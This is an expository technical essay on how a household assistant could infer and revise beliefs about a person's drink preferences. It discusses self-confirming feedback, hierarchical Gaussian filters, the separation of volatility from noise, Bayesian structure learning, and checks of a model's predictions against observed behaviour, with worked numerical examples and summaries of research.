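Some of these loops correct themselves. If Ana disliked tea enough to accept it on only 30% of evenings, the assistant's policy would soon produce evidence for coffee. In the table, the assistant gets stuck on the wrong drink only if the person accepts it more than half the time. People who are tired, polite or dependent on the assistant's help are therefore the most likely to be misread, because they are less likely to refuse.

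In one game, an investor can give money to a trustee, who makes a profit on it and decides how much to return. An investor who expects nothing back and invests nothing never finds out whether the trustee would have been generous. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* reports that healthy players often restore cooperation when it falters, whereas patients with borderline personality disorder drift towards mutual distrust and both sides earn less. This pattern fits a self-confirming belief, but it doesn't by itself show that mistaken beliefs caused the drift.

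When Ana usually accepts the drink she is given, correcting the assistant's belief requires seeing what she drinks when that belief did not affect what she was offered. She might visit a friend who has both drinks, or the assistant might be out of order for a week. Her choices on those evenings are evidence of what she would choose on her own.

Variation helps only if the assistant's model takes it into account. Suppose the assistant sets out coffee on one evening in ten, at random, but still ignores its own influence on what Ana drinks. She has tea on 82% of evenings, and the assistant becomes certain that she prefers it. If it also records which drink it set out, the coffee evenings become very informative. Someone who strongly prefers tea might take the coffee one time in five, while someone who takes whatever is waiting would do so nine times in ten. If Ana took the coffee on all three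 of three such evenings, the evidence would favour the second explanation by 91 to 1.

An active-inference agent might create this variation itself. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) extends expected free energy so that an agent also values actions that help it distinguish between models of the world. Suppose the assistant considers two models equally likely. In one, Ana has tea 90% of the time, whichever drink is waiting. In the other, she takes the waiting drink 90% of the time. Having tea waiting again would give the assistant no information about which model is right, while having coffee waiting would give it 0.53 bits on average.

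However, this curiosity fades as the assistant becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure of the first model, the expected value of the coffee evening drops to 0.025 bits, and its preference for serving the "right" drink will easily outweigh that. The method also compares only simplified versions of a larger model that the assistant has already learned. If that larger model leaves out the assistant's influence on Ana, curiosity about the alternatives will not lead it to test for that influence.

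If Ana's tastes have changed, varying her drinks later can't reveal what she originally wanted. After months of tea, letting her choose freely would measure the preference that the assistant helped to create, and asking her might do the same. A company that installs the assistant in a thousand homes could still measure the effect by choosing the first drink in each home at random and later letting everyone choose freely for a while. With the invented rate of adaptation used above, people served tea for 100 evenings would choose it 79% of the time, while otherwise identical people served coffee would choose tea 28% of the time, and the assistant would have caused the whole difference.

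## How should confidence in an inferred intention respond to change and noise?

People's preferences also change even when an assistant hasn't influenced them. Ana's assistant cannot allow for this, because it gives a cup from last winter as much weight as one from last night. Suppose Ana preferred tea for a hundred evenings, choosing it 80% of the time, and then came to prefer coffee just as strongly. Tea would lead by about 60 cups when her taste changed, and the assistant would need about another hundred evenings to get back to even odds.

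An assistant that expects people to change will give old evidence less weight. But if it discounts the past too quickly, it will mistake every uncharacteristic choice for a new preference. The right balance depends on how fast the person's intentions change, which the assistant usually has to estimate as well.

### A filter with three levels

The hierarchical Gaussian filter estimates an intention and its rate of change together. Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, describe a general version with any number of levels. They derive its updates by approximately minimizing variational free energy, so it is closely related to the models in active inference. Researchers mainly use it to describe how people learn. In studies of advice-taking, where someone has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives may change,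 it has three levels:

- $x_1$ is whether the current piece of advice is accurate (1) or inaccurate (0).
- $x_2$ is how helpful the adviser currently tends to be. It is on a logit scale, where 0 means that 50% of the advice is accurate and 2 means 88%.
- $x_3$ is the volatility of the adviser's intentions, which determines how fast $x_2$ changes.

The levels are linked as follows, where $t$ numbers the rounds:

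$$P(x_1^{(t)} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_2^{(t)}}}$$

$$x_2^{(t)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_2^{(t-1)},\; e^{\kappa x_3^{(t)} + \omega}\big), \qquad x_3^{(t)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(t-1)},\; \vartheta\big)$$

Between rounds, the adviser's helpfulness takes a random step up or down, and the steps are larger when volatility is high. The parameter $\omega$ sets the baseline rate of change, $\kappa$ sets how strongly volatility affects it, and $\vartheta$ sets how fast volatility itself changes.

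After each round, the learner compares the outcome $u$ (1 for accurate advice, 0 for inaccurate) with the probability $\hat p$ that it had given to accurate advice. It then updates its belief $\mu_2$ about the adviser's helpfulness:

$$\Delta\mu_2 = V\,(u - \hat p), \qquad \frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{\hat V} + \hat p\,(1 - \hat p)$$

The predicted variance $\hat V$ is the uncertainty left from the previous round plus the variance the learner expects from change. $V$ is the uncertainty that remains after the outcome. The change in belief equals the uncertainty of the belief times the prediction error.

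Suppose the learner's belief is 2, so it expects accurate advice 88% of the time, and the adviser then gives one bad piece of advice. The prediction error is −0.88. The belief falls only to 1.83 (86%) if the predicted variance is 0.2, but to 0.54 (63%) if the variance is 2.

If the bad advice continues and each learner's predicted variance stays the same, the second learner's belief falls below 50% after two pieces of bad advice, and the first learner's after fifteen. Their variances differ because they expect different amounts of change. At a belief of around 88%, a learner's predicted variance settles at 0.2 if the learner expects the adviser's helpfulness to move by about 0.06 per round, and at 2 if the learner expects about 0.6. A system that underestimates volatility is therefore slow to revise an outdated reading of a person and continues to treat it as precise.

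The third level can correct this. It compares what happened with the variance that the learner had predicted:

$$\delta_2 = \frac{V + (\Delta\mu_2)^2}{\hat V} - 1$$

The learner raises its estimate of volatility when $\delta_2$ is positive and lowers it when $\delta_2$ is negative. For the learner with a predicted variance of 0.2, $\delta_2$ is +0.13 after bad advice and −0.02 after good advice. If the adviser is accurate 88% of the time, as the learner expects, these changes roughly cancel out on average. A run of bad advice raises the volatility estimate, so later surprises count for more, and a learner using the full filter would lose trust in the adviser after fewer than fifteen pieces of bad advice.

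After a large surprise, the original equations for this level can give the volatility estimate a negative precision, which is meaningless. *Robust volatility updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering* (Mathys, Legrand and colleagues, 2026) introduced an approximation that avoids this.

### Advice from people with changing motives

*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people learn about advisers in this way. In each of 16 pairs of young men, one was the player and the other the adviser. On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether a lottery would come up blue or green. He saw a pie chart of the true odds, and the adviser held up a card recommending one colour. The adviser's information was right 80% of the time.

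The payments gave the adviser reason to help the player at first and then to mislead him once his score reached 35. The player gained a point for each correct prediction, lost one for each mistake, and earned bonuses for finishing above 65 or 115 points. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if he finished between 95 and 110. The player knew that the adviser had incentives of his own, but not what they were.

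The researchers compared 12 models of the players' choices. Each model learned about the advice using the three-level filter, a two-level version that held volatility fixed, or a simple rule with a constant learning rate. The models also differed in whether players used the advice, the pie chart or both, and in whether players' choices became less consistent when the adviser seemed volatile.

The most probable model was the three-level filter with both sources of information and volatility-dependent choices, which had a posterior probability of 0.78, while no other model exceeded 0.05. Its estimates of the adviser's helpfulness also matched the ratings players gave during the game. If this model is right, a player's consistency changes within a single game, so an observer who assumes a constant action precision will misjudge how much each of the player's choices reveals.

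One player's belief about his adviser became outdated halfway through the game, when the adviser stopped helping and began to mislead him. The player had expected helpful advice and little change, and he revised his estimates much more slowly than another player with a similar adviser.

In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and picked cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. The three-level filter still outperformed the simpler learning models, so people seem to track volatility even when nobody's intentions are involved. However, the data no longer favoured volatility-dependent choices. Players also gave the advice less weight, though the missing intention may not be the only reason, because the accuracy of the advice also differed between the tasks.

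Sixteen players is a small sample, and the comparison shows only which of the 12 models did best. None of the models included the reason the advisers switched between helping and misleading. Nine of the 16 advisers based that choice on the player's score, which the player could see. A model that linked the score to the advice might have predicted the switches, whereas the filter could only adjust after they happened.

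In a later experiment, reported in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues, 2020), participants had to learn the odds of a card game from experience while also judging an adviser, and they bet up to ten points on each prediction. The best model weighted each source according to its precision. In simulations, a learner that ignored volatility scored 21.6 points less on average than one that tracked it.

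Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, looked for the filter's calculations in the brain activity of 43 people. The participants' adviser was reliable for 34 trials, changeable for 102, and reliable again for the last 34. The filter must update its belief about the adviser before its estimate of volatility, and the brain responses partly followed this order. Responses related to errors about the advice peaked 445 milliseconds after the outcome, and those related to errors about volatility peaked at 535 milliseconds. But the response related to the precision of the volatility estimate came earlier than the model predicts, and the researchers found no response across the group to the precision of beliefs about the adviser.

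People were also slow to notice that the adviser had become reliable again. Their brain responses in the last phase did not differ significantly from those in the changeable phase, and the fitted model suggested that they saw the adviser as increasingly volatile. Charlton and colleagues suggest that the last phase may have been too short for people to recognize it as stable.

### Seeing too much change

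An observer can also make the opposite error and expect too much change. Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues (2024), in *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*, gave the advice task to 18 patients with a first episode of psychosis, 19 people at high risk of one, and 19 healthy controls. They compared the standard filter with a version in which the volatility estimate also drifts towards a level particular to each person, whatever the evidence. The standard filter best described the controls and the drifting version the patients, who seemed to see the adviser as increasingly volatile.

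This evidence is tentative. The difference in drift between patients and controls was no longer significant after correcting for the seven parameters tested. Two later studies, one by Charlton and colleagues and the other *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024), found that the drifting version also fitted healthy people best. A person's choices fitting that version best is therefore not in itself a sign of psychosis.

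Karvelis and colleagues also found that the filter's parameters are poor measures of an individual. They tested 39 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gets the same score both times. Most parameters had a correlation below 0.5. For $\kappa$, which links volatility to learning, it was 0.04, or 0.40 after they removed the most influential data points. The filter may describe how people learn on average, but an assistant that fitted it to Ana's choices might describe her quite differently two weeks later.

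Expecting too much change can still lead to false certainty. Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt (2019), in *Models of persecutory delusions*, imagine a customer who becomes ill after eating a loaf that his baker recommended. He decides that the baker knows nothing about bread and chooses a different loaf the next day. When that one smells odd, he concludes that the baker is trying to poison him, and he then takes even good recommendations as further proof. Diaconescu and colleagues propose that people in early psychosis give surprises too much weight, which makes their picture of others unstable, and that an overly precise belief later explains the surprises away. This is a hypothesis about psychosis, but a machine could follow the same sequence if it overreacted to a few odd actions and then settled on an extreme explanation.

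### Telling change from noise

So far, the filter has had to estimate only how fast an intention changes. Other models do this too, such as the simpler filter in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020). But an action can also be surprising because of noise, which is random variation around an unchanged intention.

Suppose the assistant tries to learn when Ana likes to have her drink. If she comes into the kitchen half an hour late, her habit may have changed, or she may have been on the phone. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, show that a learner has to estimate both possibilities together. If it knew the amount of each, its best learning rate, the share of the prediction error by which it should move its estimate, would be

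$$\alpha = \frac{w + v}{w + v + r}$$

where $w$ is the uncertainty left over from earlier observations, $v$ is the volatility and $r$ is the variance of the noise. Volatility makes it right to learn faster, and noise makes it right to learn more slowly. Both make Ana's arrival times more variable, so a learner that can adjust only one of them will use it to explain the other.

The table gives two examples for learners that use only the change in time from one evening to the next. The variance of that change is $v + 2r$.

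| True volatility | True noise | Best learning rate | What the learner wrongly assumes | What it infers | Learning rate it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.39 | Noise is 1 | Volatility is 7 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.83 | Volatility is 1 | Noise is 2.5 | 0.46 |

The first learner would expect Ana half an hour later tomorrow because of one phone call. The second would be slow to notice that she had changed her routine.

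The order of the evenings can distinguish the two causes. A delay caused by a phone call usually disappears the next evening, while a change of routine persists. Piray and Daw explain that volatility therefore raises the correlation between successive observations, while noise lowers it. In simulations, their model used this difference to estimate both volatility and noise correctly.

Their argument also casts doubt on what the advice-taking studies measured. Those studies varied how often the adviser changed strategy but did not vary noise independently, and the filter had no separate parameter for noise. People who seem to overestimate volatility, including Hauke and colleagues' patients, may instead be underestimating noise. Charlton and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot fully separate the two.

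Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, varied volatility and noise in a game where 2,532 people tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. Volatility was how much the bird moved, and noise was how much the wind blew the bags off course. On average, people learned faster when volatility was higher and more slowly when noise was higher, as they should.

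Of the participants, 349 learned faster when there was more noise, as if they mistook it for change. A second group of 315 learned more slowly when there was more change, as if they mistook it for noise. Another 526 clearly responded to both in the right direction, and the rest did not fit any of these groups. The first group reported more anxiety and depression than the second, and the second reported more problems such as gambling. These differences were modest, and across the whole sample, sensitivity to noise was not related to either set of symptoms.

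A further 723 people played games in which each observation had only two possible values, like Ana's choice between tea and coffee. A hidden animal sometimes switched sides, and waves sometimes moved the treasure or jellyfish it had left. On average, these players also distinguished change from noise. However, the researchers had told them that both existed and were independent, whereas nobody tells a household assistant what kinds of variation to expect from Ana.

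### Have AI systems tracked intentions this way?

No published AI system seems to use the hierarchical Gaussian filter to track what a person intends, so nobody knows whether doing so would make an assistant's confidence more accurate. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) uses the filter to build neural networks that learn the precision of their beliefs instead of treating it as fixed, but doesn't apply them to human intentions.

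The closest related work is in robotics. The robot in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) works beside a person and repeatedly updates a probability for each task the person might be doing. Its model allows the person to switch tasks at any time and keeps finished tasks on the list, because the person may have to redo them if the robot fails. But the designers fix the probability of switching in advance instead of having the robot learn it. A later system, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), also uses the person's gestures and the force of their touch to infer their intention.

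Allowing for even a fixed chance of switching greatly reduces false certainty. Suppose Ana's assistant keeps its two goals but assumes a 5% chance each evening that she has switched from one to the other. However many evenings in a row she drinks tea, it will never be more than about 98% sure that she prefers it, and two coffees in a row will bring this down to 43%. If the assumed chance is one in a thousand instead, the assistant can become 99.97% sure, and it will take five coffees in a row before it favours coffee, whereas it could take hundreds if the assistant assumes that she never switches.

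The limit on certainty therefore depends on a number the designers chose. A filter that learned this number from Ana's behaviour would not need the designers' guess, but it would still have to treat her switches as changes of mind or as noise.

### Ana's late evenings

Ana's switches are neither noise nor real changes, because they depend on whether she works late. The filter's response to them depends on how her late evenings are spread out. The table compares two extreme strategies on three schedules, each with 40% late evenings. One strategy always predicts tea, like a learner that treats every coffee as noise. The other predicts whatever she drank the evening before, like a learner that treats every switch as a real change.

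| When Ana works late | Correct if it always predicts tea | Correct if it predicts the previous drink |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 52% |
| For 14 evenings in a row, then not for 21 | 60% | 94% |
| On the second and fourth of every five evenings | 60% | 20% |

A learner that estimated volatility and noise well should come close to the better strategy in each row. If late evenings occurred at random, it would find no sign of change and settle on a 60% chance of tea. Its forecasts would no longer be too confident, but it would still miss the reason for the coffee.

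If she worked late for long stretches, the filter would infer that her tastes change every few weeks. Its forecasts would be right 94% of the time, which would probably satisfy anyone checking them. But it would put out the wrong drink on the first evening of every stretch, no matter how many years it had observed her. If it also stopped buying tea whenever she seemed to have stopped liking it, she would have none when her deadline passed.

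The last schedule is completely regular, but it would be treated as noise because the filter's random steps cannot represent a switch that reverses almost every evening.

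## Can a system discover that its model of a person lacks a hidden state?

Tracking volatility can partly make up for a missing cause, but no setting of the filter's parameters represents late work. To find out why Ana sometimes drinks coffee, the assistant has to change the structure of its model. Structure learning does this by inferring which hidden states and causal links a model should contain, as well as their values. In the Bayesian version, the assistant compares models by their evidence, the probability each assigns to everything observed so far.

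### What an extra state costs

In their alignment roadmap, Da Costa and colleagues write the logarithm of the evidence as accuracy minus complexity:

$$\log P(d) = E_{P(\eta \mid d)}[\,\log P(d \mid \eta)\,] \;-\; D_{KL}[\,P(\eta \mid d)\,\|\,P(\eta)\,]$$

Here $d$ is the data and $\eta$ is everything the model infers, such as its hidden states and parameters. As in variational free energy, accuracy measures fit and complexity measures how far the posterior over $\eta$ is from the prior. A model flexible enough to fit almost any record of Ana's evenings needs a large shift from prior to posterior to fit the real one, and this added complexity lowers its log evidence. If two models start out equally probable, every difference of 2.3 in log evidence multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by ten.

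Suppose the assistant watches Ana for 50 evenings. She works late on 20 of them and drinks coffee on those evenings. She drinks tea on the other 30. The assistant can see the light in her study, which is on whenever she works late.

| Model | Accuracy | Complexity | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers tea", fixed at 80% | −38.9 | 0 | −38.9 |
| One fitted rate of tea | −34.1 | 1.3 | −35.4 |
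| "Working late" state, two fitted rates | −1.9 | 4.6 | −6.5 |
| "Working late" state, choices fixed as 95% reliable | −2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |

The fitted rates can take any value from 0 to 100%, all equally likely at the start. The model with a single rate is, as before, right only on average. Its best value is 60%, with a log likelihood of −33.7. Its accuracy is slightly lower because accuracy also averages over the nearby values.

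The third model has to learn one rate for late evenings and another for the rest, which more than triples the complexity. It still beats the single-rate model by 28.9, which corresponds to odds of nearly four trillion to one. The last model does better still because its designers guessed the right pattern in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

### Adding a state

In Bayesian model expansion, the system fits a small model, adds a state whose links to the observations are uninformative at first, and fits the larger model. It keeps the new state only if accuracy rises by more than complexity. For Ana, the "working late" state adds 32.2 to the accuracy of the single-rate model and 3.3 to its complexity.

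When there is a clear cue, a system needs little data to discover the missing state. If Ana works late on four of the first ten evenings, the odds favour the new state by 66 to 1. If she works late on eight of the first twenty, they favour it by about 22,600 to 1.

Rejecting a useless state is much slower. Suppose it rained on half of the 50 evenings and Ana had tea on 60% of them, wet or dry. A model with a separate rate for rainy evenings has a log evidence of −36.5, so the odds against it are only 3 to 1. In practice, chance would make the wet and dry evenings differ a little. About 15% of irrelevant cues like this would raise the evidence, so an assistant that tried a hundred of them could expect to adopt about fifteen.

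The system can guard against this by dividing its prior probability among the hundred cues, which subtracts 4.6 from the log evidence of each model that uses one. It would then accept only about 0.1% of irrelevant cues. "Working late" would still be easily favored after this subtraction, and would be favored by millions to one even if it were one of a million candidates.

### Starting large and pruning

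Bayesian model reduction works in the other direction. The system fits one large model, then works out how probable the data would have been under simpler priors, such as one that switches off a link or fixes a rate. If $\lambda$ stands for the original prior and $\lambda'$ for a simpler one, the ratio of their evidence is

$$\frac{P_{\lambda'}(d)}{P_{\lambda}(d)} = E_{P_{\lambda}(\eta \mid d)}\left[\frac{P_{\lambda'}(\eta)}{P_{\lambda}(\eta)}\right]$$

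The average on the right uses the posterior the system already has, so the system can score many simpler models without fitting any of them. It then adopts the one with the most evidence.

When the simpler model fixes a rate at one value, the formula gives the posterior density at that value divided by the prior density there. After Ana's 50 evenings, this ratio is 0.03 for fixing her rate of tea at 80%, so the assistant should not make that simplification. The ratio for fixing it at 50% is 2.1, so the evidence slightly favours a model in which she has no preference, even though she does lean towards tea. With 200 evenings in the same proportions, the evidence would favour keeping the fitted rate by about 5 to 1.

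For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues warn against reducing a model before the system has enough data. They suggest that the system update its beliefs about states after every observation, its parameters after a small batch, and its structure after a larger batch, and that it reduce the model only after an even larger batch. They also recommend keeping several structures, because even unlimited data may not distinguish between them.

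### Without the light in the study

Suppose the assistant cannot see the light and knows only which drink Ana had. If her late evenings fall at random, the drinks do not reveal the missing state. A model with 95% reliable choices and an unknown share of late evenings predicts tea at some constant rate, just as the single-rate model does. The odds between the two models are 10 to 9 rather than even only because the first cannot represent rates below 5% or above 95%. Even a lifetime of observations would barely change those odds.

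The table shows how much the assistant could learn from other kinds of observation. The single-rate model's log evidence is −35.4 in every case.

| What the assistant can observe | Log evidence with an added state |
|---|---|
| Drinks, and a light that is always right | −6.5 |
| Drinks only, with late evenings in two stretches of ten | −16.1 |
| Drinks, and a light that is right nine times in ten | −19.7 |
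| Drinks only, with late evenings at random | −35.3 |

In the second row, the assistant uses a model in which tonight's drink depends on last night's, as it would if some hidden condition lasted several evenings. The assistant can discover that there are two kinds of evening, but not that work is the difference between them.

A calendar might work as well as the light, but neither would show whether Ana likes coffee more when she works or drinks it only to stay awake. An agent can also look for evidence about how its model should be structured, as in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. That method keeps the number of candidate models manageable by considering only those that respect symmetries in what the agent can sense and do.

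### Room for a kind of evening not yet seen

A model with a fixed number of categories has to force each new case into one of them. Nonparametric priors avoid this by always reserving some probability for a category that has not yet appeared. In one common version, the Chinese restaurant process, the next evening after $n$ evenings belongs to

$$\text{kind } k \text{ with probability } \frac{n_k}{n + \alpha}, \qquad \text{a new kind with probability } \frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

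where $n_k$ is the number of evenings of kind $k$ so far. With $\alpha = 1$, the chance of a new kind is about 2% after 50 evenings. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Earlier work in active inference used a simpler method. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, simulated how an agent might learn concepts by adding hidden states and later merging those that turn out to have the same cause. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) also used simulated agents. Da Costa and colleagues, in their synthesis of discrete-state active inference, describe how an agent can begin with spare hidden states that predict nothing in particular. If the agent has met only birds and then sees a cat, none of the states it has learned explains the cat,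 so a spare state takes on the cat's features. The number of spare states limits how much such an agent can discover.

### AXIOM and its games

The system in *AXIOM* (2025) uses these ideas on a larger scale, to learn simple video games from pixels. It describes a scene as a set of objects with positions, colours and shapes. It sorts its observations into categories, including types of object, movement and interaction.

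For each new observation $y$, it asks how well its existing categories predict it. It opens a new category if the best of them falls short of a threshold:

$$\max_c\; E[\,\log p(y \mid \Theta_c)\,] \;<\; \log p_0(y) + \log \alpha$$

$\Theta_c$ are the parameters of category $c$, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that an empty category would assign to the observation. A larger $\alpha$ makes the system more likely to add categories, up to a fixed maximum. Once it reaches the maximum, it has to put each new case into the nearest existing category, however poor the fit.

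We can apply the rule to the time Ana has her drink. Suppose the assistant knows one kind of evening, with a drink at eight o'clock give or take half an hour, and an empty category spreads its probability evenly from six to midnight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a drink more than about 83 minutes from eight opens a new category. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is about two hours. The assistant would therefore treat a drink at a quarter to ten as a new kind of evening under the first setting, but as an unusual case of the kind it already knows under the second.

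Every 500 frames, the system also tests merging some of its categories of interaction, and keeps a merger only if it lowers the expected free energy of its predictions about rewards and movements. Merging lets the system generalize. For example, after missing the ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, it can infer that missing the ball is bad anywhere along the bottom.

The researchers compared it with two established learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games with 10,000 steps of play each. The table shows average total scores over ten runs for four of the games.

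| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM has a large advantage in *Gold* and *Hunt*, and it used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. *AXIOM* claims that the system matched or beat both rivals in every game, but this does not fit the scores for *Drive* and is doubtful for *Cross*, where the system's results varied widely.

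Merging helped greatly in some games but seems to have hurt performance in *Cross*. The researchers attribute this to early mergers discouraging exploration. However, the system got its best *Cross* score, −7, when they removed its incentive to explore, so something else may be responsible. The right amount of pruning differed from game to game, and a household assistant would have to choose it without a score to guide it.

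A system can also add a category it doesn't need. In another test, the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, and the system treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. It handled the change once the researchers told it which colour changes to expect and had it identify objects by shape. An assistant could similarly mistake Ana's new mugs for a new type of object.

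None of these games contains a person whose goals the system has to infer. Da Costa and colleagues cite the results as evidence that parts of their roadmap are practical. That conclusion is fair for learning about objects. But the system has no category for a belief or a goal, and its designers chose its basic vocabulary of objects by hand.

### Searching for a model of someone's mind

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* scores only the goals on a list that it receives. *AutoToM* also searches for the mental variables that an explanation needs. A language model suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities. *AutoToM* starts with the simplest model that could answer a question about someone and considers only the most recent moment. If the result is too uncertain, it tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation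 or a belief about another person's mind, and keeps whichever addition helps most. If none helps enough, it includes an earlier moment and tries again.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she is not looking, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model leaves out her action and gives a 50% probability that she does. The search then adds her action and her goal, because using the roses suggests that she thinks they are good.

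With GPT-4o supplying the probabilities, the system answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%, and a version of the system with hand-specified models scored 82.7%. On these questions, at least, the automatic search achieved nearly all the improvement that the hand-specified models did.

The trouble lies in how it chooses between models. It scores a model $M$ for a question $q$ by

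$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - c\,|M|$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the answer given the observations $X$, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables, and $c$ is the cost of each. The score includes a penalty for complexity but no term for accuracy. A model earns a high score by giving a definite answer, whether or not it predicts the person's behaviour well.

In Kavya's case the penalty was 0.04, and the search would have stopped once the score passed −0.693, which required a 64% probability for either answer. If Ana's assistant searched by this rule with its two fixed goals, it would stop after her first cup of tea, when one goal reached 80%. More evenings would make it more confident and give it even less reason to look for a missing state.

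The rule can even penalize a better model. If the assistant considered that Ana might love coffee but think the jar is empty, it could no longer tell from her choice of tea which drink she prefers. This uncertainty would lower the score, so the search would reject the added belief. Scoring models by their evidence would avoid penalizing justified uncertainty.

*AutoToM* also claims that the system's confidence resembles people's. The paper compares it with the judgements of people who watched an animated character and guessed, for instance, which food truck the character wanted to reach. Agreement with these judgements does not establish that the system's confidence is calibrated. The five benchmarks likewise ask about invented characters in stories and simulated homes. None of these tests checked the system's conclusions against what real people turned out to want. The paper acknowledges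 that the search sometimes fails to identify a mental variable as relevant.

The system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) searches a wider space. A language model writes many short Python programs that could each explain an agent's actions, and a noise model accounts for behaviour that deviates from them. A program for Ana might need only two lines, one for late evenings and one for the rest. But if late work were not among the program's inputs, she would look like a tea-drinker with very noisy behaviour. A program could also predict her drinks without separating her wants from her habits.

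Da Costa and colleagues point out that researchers in computational psychiatry routinely use model evidence to compare models of real people's choices. Diaconescu and colleagues, for example, compared 12 models of advice-taking. But the researchers in such studies usually write the candidate models themselves, so the models leave out any cause that none of the researchers thought of.

Designers can train a neural network directly on records of behaviour instead of writing a model by hand. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 system called ToMnet. Designers don't have to specify a list of mental states for such a network, but this also leaves them without a list to check for omissions.

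### Rare motives

A motive that rarely affects behaviour leaves little evidence. Suppose Ana works late on one of 50 evenings and has coffee only on that evening. With the light as a cue, the evidence favours a model with a "working late" state over one with a single coffee rate by about 25 to 1. But if the assistant guards against false discoveries by dividing its prior among a hundred cues, the odds become about 4 to 1 against the "working late" state, so the correction that excludes coincidental cues such as rain also excludes the real motive.

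A second late evening would bring the odds back to about 4 to 1 in favour if the assistant had kept a record of the first. A system that updates after each observation, merging the first late evening with the ordinary ones and discarding the details, would have to start again.

Evidence also doesn't measure how much a motive matters. Ana might have to stay awake on the one late evening to drive someone to hospital, but that evening still counts as a single cup. A designer who wants an assistant to notice rare and important needs has to give them a higher prior than their frequency justifies, and accept more false alarms.

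### Core knowledge

The search would be hopeless if every structure were equally plausible. There are 25 possible causal networks without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about four billion billion for ten. Da Costa and colleagues therefore propose starting with core knowledge, prior knowledge that would hold in any natural environment the agent might encounter. They cite research suggesting that human infants have at least seven systems of such knowledge, about objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states.

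Good priors of this kind remove most of the candidates from the search. They also lower complexity because the agent has less to learn. Both effects appear in Ana's table, where fixing the right pattern in advance raised the log evidence from −6.5 to −2.6.

The experimental support comes from games. In earlier work, an agent learned simplified Atari games about as fast as human players do by searching over programs that could have produced them. It could do this because the researchers gave it the building blocks of the games' code, which nobody can do for the real world. When other researchers added core knowledge as a soft constraint, agents learned more like humans do. Da Costa and colleagues hypothesize that such priors become essential in more complex worlds.

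An assistant that models people would benefit from knowing from the start that others have beliefs of their own. This would lead it to consider that Ana might be wrong about the coffee jar. But core knowledge has to be general enough for any environment, so it cannot include late shifts, deadlines or caffeine. The assistant would have to learn about these from another source, perhaps a language model trained on what people have written about their lives, and it would also pick up that model's mistaken assumptions about people.

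Strong priors can also restore the certainty that structure learning was supposed to correct. If Ana had coffee on her free evenings and tea when she worked late, the model that fixed the opposite pattern at 95% would have a log evidence of −149.8, while the model with two fitted rates would still have −6.5. Da Costa and colleagues give as an example of core knowledge that objects cannot interact at a distance but agents can. They write that if two things seem to affect each other from afar, an observer can infer "with certainty" that at least one is an agent. An observer using this rule would wrongly conclude that at least one of a pair of magnets is an agent. It could revise that conclusion if the rule were a soft constraint, but not if the rule gave the alternative a probability of zero.

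## How can a system tell that none of its hypotheses about a person fits?

Model evidence and posteriors only rank the hypotheses a system already has, and the ranking doesn't show how badly the top one predicts what Ana drinks. To find that out, the assistant has to compare a hypothesis's predictions with the record of what she drank.

### Checking predictions against the record

After 50 evenings on which Ana has had 30 teas and 20 coffees, the odds favour "prefers tea" over "prefers coffee" by about a million to one. But if "prefers tea" means choosing tea 80% of the time, she should have had about 40 teas. The standard deviation of that count is $\sqrt{50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 2.8$, so 30 teas is 3.5 standard deviations too few. Someone who preferred tea would have 30 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such periods. "Prefers coffee", under which she should have had about 10 teas,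 fits even worse, with an error of 7.1 standard deviations.

| Evenings | Teas | Odds for "prefers tea" over "prefers coffee" | Shortfall of tea under "prefers tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 256 to 1 | 2.2 standard deviations |
| 50 | 30 | A million to one | 3.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 60 | A trillion to one | 5.0 standard deviations |

Both columns on the right come from the same cups. As the evenings pass, the assistant becomes more confident in "prefers tea", while the record shows more and more clearly that the hypothesis is false.

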